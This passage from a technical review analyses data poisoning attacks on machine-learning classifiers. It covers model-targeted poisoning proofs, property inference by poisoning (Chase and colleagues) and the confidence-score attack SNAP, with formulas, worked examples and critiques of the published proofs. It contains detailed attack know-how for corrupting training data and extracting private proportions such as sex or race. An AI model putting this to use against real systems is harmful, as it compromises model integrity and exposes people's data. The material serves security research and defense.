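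The attack can fail in the capped example. Suppose the records have a mean of 0.6, so the cap holds the model at 0.3, and the attacker's target is 0. Every small change to the data leaves the model at 0.3, so the semi-derivative is zero in every direction and the attack stops. This happens even if the attacker is allowed to lower every record by 0.6, which would reach the target exactly. The loss is convex, the constraint is linear, the solution is unique and the distance is squared, but $G$ is flat around the original data and so isn't strongly convex in the data. A gradient method that ignored the cap would keep lowering the records until their mean fell below 0.3 and the model began to move.

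Research on nested optimisation gives no reason to expect better in general. Xiao and Chen (2024), in *Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization*, show that the overall objective can be non-convex even when both levels are convex and the inner solution is unique. When the inner problem has constraints, even weak convexity, which allows some downward curvature, is generally infeasible to verify, according to *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025).

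Strong convexity can fail even without a cap. If the attacker raises one record and lowers another by the same amount, the mean does not change, and neither does $G$. The curvature in that direction is zero, so $\sigma$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any progress. More generally, a data set usually contains far more numbers than the model has parameters. If the model changes smoothly with the data near the target, some direction of change must leave $G$ flat to second order.

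Part of the result might hold under a weaker assumption. The proof uses strong convexity only to show that the slope is steep whenever the gap is large. For a smooth squared distance, the slope has this property if the attacker can always push the model in any direction at some minimum rate. The uncapped mean meets this condition. If the limits allow it, a single step that raises all 100 records by 0.5 takes the model from 0 to 0.5. The capped model with a mean of 0.6 doesn't meet the condition, because the attacker can't push that model at all.

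The finite bound $L$ on the second derivative also rules out kinks in $G$, where the slope changes abruptly. The theorem therefore covers only smooth $G$, even though Wang and colleagues designed the method for cases where $G$ may not be smooth. The model itself can still have a kink if squaring removes it. For example, if the model is $|x|$ and the target is 0, $G$ is $x^2$. But in the interior of the permitted range, a smooth $G$ has an ordinary gradient, so semi-derivative descent there is just gradient descent.

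The bound can't be dropped, because steepest descent can fail on kinked functions, even convex ones. *A Quasi-Newton Approach to Nonsmooth Convex Optimization Problems in Machine Learning* (2008) plots Wolfe's 1975 example, in which the search zigzags towards a point that isn't a minimum. Asl and Overton found the same kind of failure on a simple convex function with a standard rule for choosing step lengths (*Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search*, 2017).

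The theorem covers moving all the records at once in the steepest direction, but the attack alters one record per step and chooses it by its response to a random change. The proof also doesn't show that a full step stays within the permitted changes.

*First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) gives a more cautious result for inner problems with linear inequality constraints. It allows the overall objective to be both kinked and non-convex, and aims for Goldstein stationarity, where some weighted average of the nearby slopes is close to zero. An attack can meet this condition without reaching its target, as the stalled attack on the capped model does.

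### The lane-change experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a support vector machine that predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes. The data came from NGSIM US-101, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded every tenth of a second. The model used two features, sideways speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. When trained on clean data, it gave them weights of −7.64 and −13.34 and identified 93% of lane changes with no false alarms.

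The attacker wanted the two weights to be equal. The attack made them equal by slightly changing four records, which visibly rotated the decision boundary. A gradient-based attack progressed more slowly and stopped after a few steps.

*Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, explains why the gradient method stalls. The attack targeted a support vector machine that distinguishes cars from trucks. The gradient method ignores inequality constraints and calculates the model's response from the records exactly on the margin. When no such records remain, the calculated gradient is zero. The semi-derivative method continued and equalised the weights, initially −11.2 and −2.5, after altering six records. But without records on the margin, the model's constant term is no longer unique, so the conditions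 for the semi-derivative formula also fail, though the formula still gives a usable change in the weights.

One test with two features is little evidence of how the method would perform with hundreds. The lane-change paper doesn't give the number of training records, so we can't calculate what share of them the four altered records made up. The experiment also doesn't quite match the theorem, because the attacker minimised $(w_1-w_2)^2$ instead of the distance to one target model. That expression is zero for every model with equal weights.

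The lane-change model also did not have to obey any physical limits. The limits on speed and distance applied to the altered records, and the constraints on the model were only the usual way of writing the hinge loss. The 2024 paper is closer to the intended use. Its model estimates queue lengths at a traffic light by fitting a line whose slope must stay within bounds. But the attacker in that paper wanted to push the estimate as far as possible from its original value, rather than towards a target.

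The semi-derivative attack and an improved gradient attack did equally well for the first dozen or so steps. At step 13, the slope reached its bound. The gradient attack kept making changes meant to tilt the line further, but they moved it sideways and undid some of the damage. The semi-derivative attack changed direction and kept increasing the error, though more slowly. In a simulation where the traffic lights relied on the estimated queues, the attack increased total delay by an average of 8% in medium traffic and 15% in heavy traffic. These results are better evidence than the lane-change test that constraints matter, but they aren't evidence of convergence to a target.

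### Compared with adding records

| | Adding records (Suya and colleagues) | Altering records (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | New records with any permitted features and labels | Small changes to the features of existing records |
| What the attacker knows | All the clean data and the training method | The same |
| Main assumptions | Convex loss, suitable regularisation, attainable target | Unique solution, attainable target, squared distance strongly convex in the data |
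| What the theorem proves | One of the first $T$ models is within order $\log T/T$ of the target, in loss-based distance | Squared parameter distance shrinks by a fixed factor at each step |

The geometric rate counts retraining steps, not poisoned records, and the attacker may alter the same record many times, so a much faster rate does not necessarily mean fewer poisoned records. Altering records and adding them also have different limits. If all 100 clean records are 0, an attacker can raise the mean to 0.5 by changing 50 of them to 1 or by adding 100 new records of 1. If the attacker can change each record by at most 0.1, altering records cannot raise the mean above 0.1, but adding records can still raise it to 0.5.

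More importantly, a reader can check the assumptions for added records, and a support vector machine with a squared penalty and limited feature values meets them for targets in the interior of the attainable range. But the crucial assumption for altered records often fails.

Constraints also seem to cause fewer problems for the older proof. Suya and colleagues never differentiate the trained model with respect to the data, so kinks don't affect their proof. Regret bounds also apply to learners restricted to a fixed convex set, such as slopes between two bounds. With the squared penalty, adding one record to many others still changes the best model in that set only slightly. Their argument therefore appears to extend to fixed convex limits on the parameters, but not to limits that change with the data.

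Altered records, or lightly modified copies of real ones, may be harder to spot. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues adapted their attack to add records, starting from copies of real ones near the margin. The adapted attack needed nine added records to equalise the weights of the car-and-truck model, while Suya and colleagues' method needed four. Outlier detectors trained on clean data caught all four of the records from Suya and colleagues' method and none of the nine. However, that method searches whatever set of records the attacker permits, so an attacker could exclude conspicuous ones, though the attack would then probably need more records.

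### Models with several solutions

The 2025 theorem requires training to have a unique solution, which rules out most neural networks. Wang, Wang and Ban (2024), in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, study how the whole set of solutions moves when the data change. They prove, under further technical conditions, that when a fully connected network fits its training data perfectly, a small change in the data shifts each layer's set of solutions by at most a constant times the size of the change.

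Their simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. If it is trained to turn 1 into 2 and 2 into 4, it can end up with any pair of weights whose product is 2. If an attacker changes the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6, the product becomes 2.5. This moves the curve of solutions, but the attacker can't choose a point on it, because the weights (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1) give identical predictions on every record. For such a network, it makes more sense to target the predictions than the parameters.

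Wang, Wang and Ban also estimated, without retraining, how the weights of a 56-layer image network would change if ten images were altered. The estimated weights fitted the altered images well, but they had moved about three and a half times as far as the weights did when the network was actually retrained. The fit worsened quickly for larger alterations. An attacker trying to steer a model to particular weights would need more accurate predictions.

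They mention model-targeted poisoning as a possible use but don't try it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues said they were working on an attack for models with several solutions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version with a proof of convergence to a chosen target.

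## Why does poisoning make a model reveal how common a trait is?

The property inference attack by Chase and colleagues depends only on the labels that the finished model predicts, so an attacker can learn about the training data without controlling the model's parameters. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions give the attacker the same information. The attack therefore needs neither a convex loss nor a unique solution.

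### The game

Chase and colleagues define success through a game between the attacker and the victim. It resembles the spam-filter game of Suri and Evans, with an extra step in which the attacker contributes records:

1. A hidden coin flip decides whether the property occurs in a fraction $t_0$ or a larger fraction $t_1$ of the clean population. The victim draws $(1-p)n$ clean records from that population.
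2. The attacker, who hasn't seen the coin or the clean records, submits $pn$ poisoned records.
3. The victim trains a model on all $n$ records.
4. The attacker sends queries to the model and sees only the predicted labels.
5. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

A blind guess between the two candidate fractions is right half the time. The attacker knows both fractions, the training method and the size of the training set. The attacker also needs similar records with and without the property, which are sometimes easy to find. For example, anyone can collect emails with a negative tone.

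The game also assumes that the two worlds differ only in the share of records with the property. If the property is "female", the women in a data set that is 30% female must have the same spread of ages, jobs and incomes as the women in one that is 70% female. In real organisations, women's ages, jobs and incomes often vary with the share of women, so an attacker's samples may misrepresent one or both worlds.

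### How the added records work

Suppose the victim's model predicts whether a person has a high income (label 1) or not (label 0), and the attacker wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the clean records describe women. The attacker collects ordinary records of women and labels every one of them "high income". With 1,000 training records and a poisoning share of 10%, the women in the training set divide up like this:

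| | 30% of clean records are women | 70% of clean records are women |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records of women | 270 | 630 |
| Poisoned records of women | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned records as a share of all women | 27% | 14% |

The same hundred records make up about twice as large a share of the women in the first world as in the second, so they have a bigger effect on what the model learns about women in the first world.

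Suppose that 37.5% of women with one particular combination of age, education and job have a high income in the clean population. The attacker's records come from the same population of women, so each combination is as common among them as among the clean records. In the first world, 27% of the training records with this combination are poisoned, and all of those carry label 1. Of the remaining records, 37.5% also carry label 1, which brings the total to 54%. In the second world the total is 46%. An accurate model predicts the more common label, so it predicts "high income" in the first world and "not high income" in the second. The attacker can therefore tell which world the model was trained in from a single query about such a woman.

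In general, if $q$ is the clean probability of label 1 for a record with the property, and $t$ is the fraction of clean records with the property, then the probability after poisoning is

$$\tilde q \;=\; \frac{p}{p+t(1-p)}\;+\;\frac{t(1-p)}{p+t(1-p)}\;q$$

The first fraction is the chance that a training record with the property is poisoned, and the second is the chance that it is clean. With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.375$, the formula gives 0.54 for $t=0.3$ and 0.46 for $t=0.7$.

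When $p$ is zero, $t$ drops out of the formula and $\tilde q$ equals $q$. In this game, the best possible classifier for the clean data is therefore the same in both worlds, and its labels reveal nothing about the mix. An unpoisoned model reveals something only because it falls short of that classifier. Poisoning makes the best possible classifier depend on $t$.

The predicted label changes from 0 to 1 when $\tilde q$ passes one half, which happens when

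$$t\;\le\;\frac{p}{(1-p)(1-2q)}$$

Each borderline record therefore works as a test of whether the property is rarer than a certain level. At a poisoning share of 10%, the levels are:

| Clean probability of label 1 | The ideal model predicts 1 if the property's frequency is below |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.30 | 28% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.375 | 44% |
| 0.40 | 56% |
| 0.42 | 69% |

An attacker who knew these probabilities exactly could estimate the property's frequency by querying a range of records, without starting from two candidate frequencies. To distinguish 30% from 70%, the attacker can use any record with a clean probability between 0.315 and 0.421. Records outside this range get the same label at both frequencies, 0 if they are below it and 1 if they are above it.

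The attack works only if the model can infer from a record's features whether the record has the property, as a spam filter can infer an email's tone. If the features are unrelated to the property, the model can't learn to treat records with the property differently, so the poisoned labels affect all records alike.

### What the theorem guarantees

Real training doesn't produce the ideal classifier, so Chase and colleagues prove a version of the result, Theorem 9, for learners that come close to the lowest possible error. For every mixture of poisoned records, clean records with the property and clean records without it, the trained model's error on that mixture must be within $\epsilon$ of the lowest any classifier could achieve, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ normally shrink as the training set grows.

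The theorem also needs enough borderline records. A safety margin $\tau$ narrows the window to

$$\frac12-\frac{p-2\tau t_0}{2t_0(1-p)}\;\le\; q\;<\;\frac12-\frac{p+2\tau t_1}{2t_1(1-p)}$$

so that $\tilde q$ is clearly above one half in the first world and clearly below it in the second. If, for some $\tau$, the share of clean records that have the property and fall in this window is more than $2\epsilon/\tau$, then the attacker wins the game with probability at least $1-2\delta$. (Chase and colleagues write the window in terms of a record's "signed certainty", which is $1-2q$.)

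The proof shows that a nearly optimal learner can't afford to get the window wrong. Going against the more common label on a record costs some accuracy, and the cost is twice the distance between $\tilde q$ and one half. For records in the window, this distance is at least $\tau t/(p+t(1-p))$. Poisoning also makes records with the property more frequent, by a factor of $(p+t(1-p))/t$, and the two expressions cancel. If a share $m$ of the clean records lies in the window and the model answers more than a quarter of them against the more common label, its excess error is more than

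$$2\tau\times\tfrac14\times m=\tfrac12\,\tau m$$

When $m$ exceeds $2\epsilon/\tau$, this is more than $\epsilon$, which contradicts the assumption about the learner. So the model must give label 1 to at least three quarters of the window in the first world and to at most one quarter in the second. The attacker queries random records from the window and checks whether most of them get label 1. For $\delta=0.01$, the formula in the proof gives about 37 queries.

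The argument applies to any kind of model, and training may be random, but the condition on accuracy is strict. In the example with fractions of 30% and 70% and a poisoning share of 10%, the window exists only for $\tau$ below about 0.048, so the required share of borderline records is always more than $42\epsilon$. Only 30% of the clean records in the first world have the property, so even if every one of them had the ideal label probability, the learner would have to come within about 0.7 percentage points of the best possible error. With a more realistic margin of $\tau=0.02$, the window runs from 0.337 to 0.398. For a learner within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible error, 10% of all clean records would then need to have the property and lie in that window.

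Nobody knows the best possible error rate for real census data, but a simple model trained on a thousand records is unlikely to come as close to it as the theorem requires. The theorem explains why the attack can work on accurate models, but it probably doesn't cover most of the experiments.

### The practical attack

The attacker in the experiments doesn't know $q$ for any record and has to estimate which records are borderline. Chase and colleagues divide the work into three parts.

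**Poisoned records.** The attacker chooses whether the poisoned records have the property and which label they carry. When the two candidate fractions add up to less than 1, the attacker uses records with the property, and otherwise records without it, so the poison goes into the rarer group. For example, suppose the attacker wants to tell whether 80% or 90% of records have the property, and poisoned records make up 10% of the training data. Poisoned records with the property would make up 12% of all records with it if the fraction is 80%, and 11% if it is 90%, which is hardly a difference. Poisoned records without the property would make up 36% or 53% of their group. The attacker then gives the poisoned records the label that is less common in the chosen group, because reinforcing the usual label would change little.

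**Queries.** The attacker trains a collection of models on small samples, half with the property and half without, and has them vote on each candidate record. The attacker selects as queries the records that 30% to 70% of the models label 1, along with the poisoned records themselves. The votes measure how much the models disagree, which overlaps with how uncertain the label is but isn't identical to it. If 37.5% of people with a certain profile have a high income, well-trained models should nearly all predict a low one, so the record would not be selected. Chase and colleagues accept that the estimates are error-prone, so they choose a wider range than the theorem suggests and discard useless queries in the next step.

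To guess which world the victim's model comes from, the attacker builds many shadow models for each world. Each one trains on a fresh sample with that world's fraction of the property, plus the same poisoned records that the victim receives. The attacker sends every shadow model the same queries and records each model's answers as a row of zeros and ones. The attacker then trains a linear model on these rows to predict the world, with a penalty on its weights to keep it from relying on accidental patterns. Finally, the attacker sends the same queries to the victim's model and gives its answers to the linear model, which produces the guess.

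The theorem's attacker counts every query equally. The linear model generalises this by giving each answer its own weight, so a query whose answer hardly differs between the worlds has little influence.

### The Census and Enron experiments

The main tests used two public collections. One contains 299,285 US census records from 1994 and 1995, each with 41 attributes, and the task is to predict whether someone earns over \$50,000 a year. The other contains 33,717 emails from the energy company Enron, and the task is to recognise spam. The attacker tried to distinguish these pairs of fractions:

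| Data | Property | Fractions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Female | 40% and 60% |
| Census | Black | 10% and 25% |
| Census | Random yes-or-no feature | 5% and 15% |
| Enron | Negative tone | 5% and 10% |
| Enron | Random yes-or-no feature | 30% and 70% |

Sex and race are columns in the census data. The emails have no column for tone, so Chase and colleagues used standard sentiment-analysis software to decide which emails were negative. For the random features, they added a column of coin flips unrelated to the label or anything else in the record. Such a column doesn't help a model predict the label, so one might expect the model to reveal nothing about it.

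In most of the tests, the victim trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 census records or 2,000 emails. The attacker sent 1,000 queries about census records but only 500 about emails, because the email collection had fewer uncertain messages to choose from. Without poisoning, the attacker's guesses were mostly not much better than chance. With a poisoning share of about 10%, more than 90% of the guesses were right for every property. On the census data, 4–5% was enough, or 40 to 50 added records.

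The random features were among the easiest targets once the attacker added records. This fits the mechanism, because the attacker creates the link between property and label and doesn't need an existing one. Since a random feature has no link to the label in the clean data, any effect it has on the model's predictions comes from the poisoned records or from chance.

The poisoned model also changes in ways a victim could notice. Because all the poisoned records in these tests carried label 1, the model predicts label 1 more often. This tends to raise its recall (the share of actual positives it finds) and lower its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct). Precision fell faster on the census data than on the emails, but the attacker also needed fewer poisoned census records.

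### Compared with reading the weights

Chase and colleagues compared their attack with Ganju's, which uses a network's weights and no poisoning. Each figure is the percentage of correct guesses on census data with 1,000 training records. Ganju's attack used 1,000 shadow models.

| Property | Weights, no poisoning | Labels only, no poisoning | Labels only, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% share) |
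| Black | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% share) |
| Random feature | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% share) |

The poisoning attack needed only 100 shadow models for the results in the last column, and 50 were enough when the poisoning share was 10%. For the property "female", it took 161 seconds, while the weight-based attack took 1,533 seconds.

The comparison gives each attacker a different advantage, so it doesn't show that one method is better in general. Without poisoning, weights revealed far more about sex and race than labels did. They could do so because a model trained on a limited sample, with a limited form, depends somewhat on the mix of people in that sample. For the random feature, seeing every weight was barely better than tossing a coin, because a model carries hardly any trace of how common a column's values are when the column doesn't help it predict. Adding a few dozen poisoned records makes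 the column useful for prediction, so the model comes to depend on how common those values are.

Attackers who see only the model's predicted labels are severely limited. Apart from the poisoning attack, *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found only one earlier attack designed for this setting. Attackers who also see the model's confidence scores can sometimes do well without poisoning the training data. On a newer version of the census data, the paper's attack using these scores distinguished training data with 20% women from training data with 50% women with 90% accuracy, compared with 79% for the attack using the model's weights. Poisoning therefore matters most for attackers who see only labels, and for properties that the model would otherwise ignore.

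### Adding too many records

More poisoned records don't always help the attacker. On the emails, the attack on negative tone became less accurate beyond a certain poisoning share, and the attack on the random feature began to lose accuracy at around 30%. Chase and colleagues point out that if the attacker supplied the entire training set, the model would contain no information about anyone else's records.

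The formula for $\tilde q$ shows that the useful records run out much earlier than that. For fractions of 30% and 70%, the window changes with the poisoning share as follows:

| Poisoning share | Clean probabilities that give different labels in the two worlds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 30% | 0 to 0.19 |
| 40% | 0 to 0.02 |
| 45% | none |

Once the poisoned records outnumber the clean records with the property, label 1 is the majority label for every record with the property, whatever its clean probability. In the world where the property is rarer, this happens at a poisoning share of $t_0/(1+t_0)$, or 23% in this example, and the window is widest at that point. Adding more poisoned records changes no labels in that world but keeps flipping labels in the other, until the two worlds give the same labels at $t_1/(1+t_1)$, or 41%. The decline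 that Chase and colleagues saw at around 30% falls between these two shares.

A rare property reaches both points sooner. For negative tone, where the two fractions are 5% and 10%, the window is widest at a poisoning share of about 5% and closes at about 9%. This may be why the tone attack declined first. Chase and colleagues give two other reasons: tone isn't a feature in the data, and its two fractions are the closest together of any they tested.

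But the attack on tone was still over 90% accurate at a poisoning share of 9–10%, where the window for an ideal classifier has closed or is about to. The attack on the random census feature also showed no such decline up to 20%, although its window closes at 13%. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so it can't learn the poisoned pattern perfectly, and some records probably keep their original label at higher poisoning shares than the formula predicts. An attacker can find those records with shadow models, which have the same limitation, and can also use the shadow models to try several poisoning shares before submitting anything.

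### Why a better model can leak more

Researchers usually associate privacy leaks with overfitting, where a model fits accidental details of its training records instead of the general pattern. Membership inference benefits from overfitting because an overfitted model responds differently to records it has seen. The theorem for property inference predicts that this attack works better when the model overfits less. The attacker needs the model to learn the true label probabilities of the mixed data, including the small shift that the poisoned records cause. A model that learns these probabilities accurately will give the expected answers to borderline queries. An overfitted model's answers depend more on which records happened to be in the sample, and this noise hides the shift.

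Chase and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the training set from 100 to 1,500 records, and accuracy rose with size. They also attacked neural networks of increasing depth on the census data:

| Hidden layers | Training records | Shadow models | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 | 97% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 600 | 94% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 600 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 600 | 81% |
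| 5 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 92% |

The deeper networks also had wider layers, and with only 1,000 records they could overfit more easily. Giving the deepest network ten times as many records recovered much of the lost accuracy. The attacker also had more shadow models in that test, so better generalisation may not explain all of the improvement.

A later poisoning attack, which uses confidence scores, supports the same conclusion (*SNAP*; Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022). Moving from one layer to two in the victim's network improved both the attack and the network's performance on its own task. With six layers the network overfitted, and the attack's accuracy was at least 17% lower than with two. This test separates depth from generalisation better than the first one, because the attack improved with depth for as long as the model did. Larger training sets helped here too. Suri, Lu and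 colleagues also report a connection between generalisation and leakage when the data is not poisoned.

The usual advice to protect privacy by collecting more data and avoiding overfitting therefore doesn't help against this attack. For the same reason, Chase and colleagues expect differential privacy to weaken the attack only by making the model less accurate.

### Face images and an independent test

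The 2021 preprint covered only tables and text, but the version Chase and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022 also has results for photographs. The victim trained an 18-layer image network to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and the attacker wanted to know whether 30% or 70% of the faces were male. According to *SNAP*, the attacker guessed correctly 73% of the time without poisoning, 92% with a poisoning share of 5%, and 97% with 10%. The attack required a great deal of computation because it used 500 shadow models, each a full image network.

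The result matters because photographs don't list sex as a separate feature, so the network has to recognise it from pixels before the poisoned labels can shift its predictions for men and not for women. But the gap between 30% and 70% is large, and the attack already did considerably better than chance without any added records.

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran the attack on census data, rebuilding it with help from its designers because the code wasn't public. Their version used 500 shadow models, 1,000 queries and 1,500 training records per shadow model. Some of its results were much weaker than the original results. The last column below gives the window that the formula for $\tilde q$ predicts in each case.

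| Property | Fractions compared | Poisoning share | Correct guesses | Clean probabilities in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% and 25% | 2% | 58% | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Black | 10% and 25% | 3.7% | 97% | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Female | 30% and 50% | 3% | 57% | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Female | 30% and 50% | 4.5% | 70% | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Private-sector worker | 20% and 40% | 1.1% | 56% | 0.47 to 0.49 |
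| White man | 15% and 30% | 5.7% | 65% | 0.30 to 0.40 |

For race, the rebuilt attack confirms the original finding, since 97% accuracy at a 3.7% share is at least as good as 97% at 5%. The formula also explains much of the pattern. Three of the four narrowest windows gave results close to chance, and the widest gave the best result. The exception is "white man", where the window was almost as wide as in the best case but the attack did poorly. Width alone doesn't determine the result, because the attack depends on how many records fall inside the window, and these tests came from two different census data sets.

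The results conflict on whether a poisoning share of 3% is enough to reveal the proportion of women. The original paper reports 99% accuracy at that share, but the rebuilt attack, the closest attempt to repeat the result, reached 57%. The original compared 40% with 60% instead of 30% with 50%, but that should have made the task harder. The window for that comparison runs only from 0.461 to 0.474, so an ideal classifier would give different labels to very few women. The linear model could still have succeeded by combining many queries whose answers differ only slightly in frequency between the two worlds, which the theorem doesn't consider. If so, it isn't clear why the rebuilt attack, which used more shadow models and larger samples, couldn't do the same.

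## How can the proportion be read from a model's confidence scores?

An attacker who sees only a predicted label learns only whether the model's probability is above or below 50%. Suppose poisoning raises a woman's predicted chance of a high income from 10% to 38% if the property is rare, and to 20% if it is common. The label is "not high income" either way, so an attacker who sees only labels can't use her record to tell the two cases apart. Many models also return a confidence score, the probability they assign to each label, and an attacker who sees 38% or 20% can tell which case is true.

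SNAP, which Chaudhari and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, relies on these scores. As before, the attacker adds records and then decides whether the fraction is $t_0$ or a larger $t_1$. Four shadow models per fraction are enough, whereas earlier attacks trained hundreds or thousands.

### How flipped labels move the scores

The attacker first works out which label most records with the property have. They then collect ordinary records that have both the property and that label, and switch the label on each one. In one test, the property was "woman working in sales" and the victim's model predicted whether a person had a high income. Most women in sales don't, so the attacker submitted records of low-income saleswomen labelled "high income".

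Chaudhari and colleagues measure the effect in logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 10% has a logit of about $-2.2$, and 90% has a logit of about $2.2$. All the logits below are for the flipped label, which here is "high income".

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the logit after poisoning, $\tilde\phi$, in terms of the clean logit $\phi$:

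$$\tilde\phi=\log\big[\,a+e^{\phi}(1+a)\,\big],\qquad a=\frac{p}{\pi\,t\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the poisoning share, $t$ is the fraction of clean records with the property, and $\pi$ is the share of those records that carry the majority label. The value $a$ is the number of poisoned records per clean record that has both the property and the majority label.

Take a training set of 10,000 records, 40 of them poisoned, so that $p$ is 0.4%. The attacker wants to know whether saleswomen make up 1% or 3.5% of the clean records, and 90% of saleswomen carry the majority label. In the first world about 90 clean records have the property and the majority label, so $a=40/90\approx0.45$. In the second world there are about 314, so $a\approx0.13$. For a woman whose clean probability of the flipped label is 10%, the odds are $0.111$, and the theorem gives

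$$\log(0.446+0.111\times1.446)\approx-0.50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log(0.127+0.111\times1.127)\approx-1.38$$

Her logit therefore rises from $-2.2$ to $-0.5$ in the first world, but only to $-1.4$ in the second. The same calculation for two other women shows a further effect:

| Clean probability of the flipped label | Clean logit | Poisoned logit, 1% world | Poisoned logit, 3.5% world |
|---|---|---|---|
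| 5% | −2.94 | −0.65 | −1.68 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −0.50 | −1.38 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −0.21 | −0.89 |

Before poisoning, the logits of these three women span 1.56 units. Afterwards they span 0.44 units in the first world and 0.78 in the second. Poisoning adds $a$ to everyone's odds, which raises odds of 0.05 by a larger proportion than odds of 0.25, so the lowest logits rise the most. In this example, the two worlds' logits no longer overlap after poisoning, since the highest in the second world is below the lowest in the first.

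The theorem assumes that the model's confidence is exactly the true probability of the label in the mixed data. Unlike Theorem 9 of Chase and colleagues, it doesn't allow for an imperfect learner or guarantee that the attacker wins. In the one comparison that Chaudhari and colleagues plot, the logits of neural networks trained on the Adult census data closely followed the theory for two properties.

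### Checking the formula

Counting records gives a slightly different answer from the theorem. The poisoned records come from the same population as the clean saleswomen with the majority label. For any combination of features, there are therefore $a$ poisoned records for every clean record with the majority label. The poisoned records all carry the flipped label, so they add $a$ to its odds and change nothing else:

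$$\tilde\phi=\log\big[\,a+e^{\phi}\,\big]$$

A direct use of Bayes' rule gives the same expression, without the factor $(1+a)$ that multiplies the clean odds in the theorem.

The extra factor comes from a step in the proof in the paper's appendix. The step needs the number of clean records with a given combination of features, but the proof counts only those that also have the majority label. In the example, the calculated poisoned share of records like the 10% woman's is therefore 31%, when the correct share is 29%.

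A factor of this form would be correct if the attacker drew the poisoned records from everyone with the property, regardless of label, as Chase and colleagues' attacker does. But $\pi$ would then drop out of $a$. The printed formula combines this factor with a $\pi$ that belongs to the other way of sampling.

Without the factor, the two logits in the example are $-0.58$ and $-1.43$ instead of $-0.50$ and $-1.38$, and the gap between the worlds is 0.85 instead of 0.88. The difference stays small for records like this one because the factor can't raise a logit by more than $\log(1+e^\phi)$, however many records the attacker adds. This limit is 0.11 for a clean probability of 10% and 0.69 for 50%, but the attacker mostly queries records whose clean probability is low. The attack also learns the logits from shadow models, so it doesn't rely on the formula to tell the worlds apart. The formula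 only helps the attacker decide how many records to add.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

To learn what logits to expect at each fraction, the attacker uses similar data of their own to train eight shadow models. In four of the training sets, a fraction $t_0$ of the records have the property, and in the other four, a fraction $t_1$ do. All eight models also train on the poisoned records. The attacker then queries them with fresh records that have the property and the majority label, and fits one bell curve to the logits from the $t_0$ models and another to those from the $t_1$ models.

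The earlier attack on labels used each shadow model as a single training example for a second classifier, so it needed many shadow models. The best membership inference attacks also fit curves to logits, but they take only one logit from each model because they target one record. SNAP pools the logits of every queried record with the property, so each shadow model supplies hundreds of logits.

The attacker places the threshold $T$ where the two curves cross:

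$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0}\,e^{-(T-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\,e^{-(T-\mu_1)^2/2\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the means of the two curves and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are their standard deviations. This choice minimises the sum of the two error rates, the share of first-world logits below $T$ and the share of second-world logits above it. If the curves are equally wide, $T$ is halfway between the means. Finally, the attacker queries the victim's model and guesses the smaller fraction if most of the logits are above $T$.

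A second theorem predicts where the curves will be. Suppose the clean logits of saleswomen follow a bell curve with a mean of $-2.2$ and a standard deviation of 1. With 0.4% poisoning, the theorem puts the first world's mean at $-0.45$ with a standard deviation of 0.46, and the second world's mean at $-1.35$ with a standard deviation of 0.71. The curves cross at $-0.95$, so 14% of first-world logits and 29% of second-world logits fall on the wrong side of that point.

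(The printed solution for $T$ contains a slip that doubles one term when the curves differ in width. Here it would put the threshold at $-1.08$ and make the total error slightly worse than simply taking the midpoint.)

The poisoned logits can't follow a bell curve exactly, even if the clean ones do. Since the odds can't fall below $a$, no logit in the first world can be below $\log 0.45$, or about $-0.8$, so the distribution has no lower tail. Chaudhari and colleagues accept the bell curve as an approximation for small poisoning shares. They suggest adding enough records for the predicted variance to fall below about 0.15, which they found gave high accuracy.

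With 29% of answers misleading, a single query isn't reliable, but a majority vote can be. For an error rate of $\alpha$ per query, the paper's formula for the number of queries is

$$\frac{2(1+2\alpha)\log(1/\epsilon)}{(1-2\alpha)^2}$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to 1% gives 80 queries in the example. If each answer were right or wrong independently, a vote over them would be wrong at most 1% of the time.

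The answers aren't fully independent, though, because they all come from one trained model. An unusual training run could shift most of its logits in the same direction, and more queries wouldn't correct that. One experiment fits this concern. For the share of private-sector workers in the Adult data, with 5% poisoning, the formula gave about 260 as the number of queries needed. The attack was already 92% accurate with 100, and more queries didn't improve it.

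### Accuracy on four data sets

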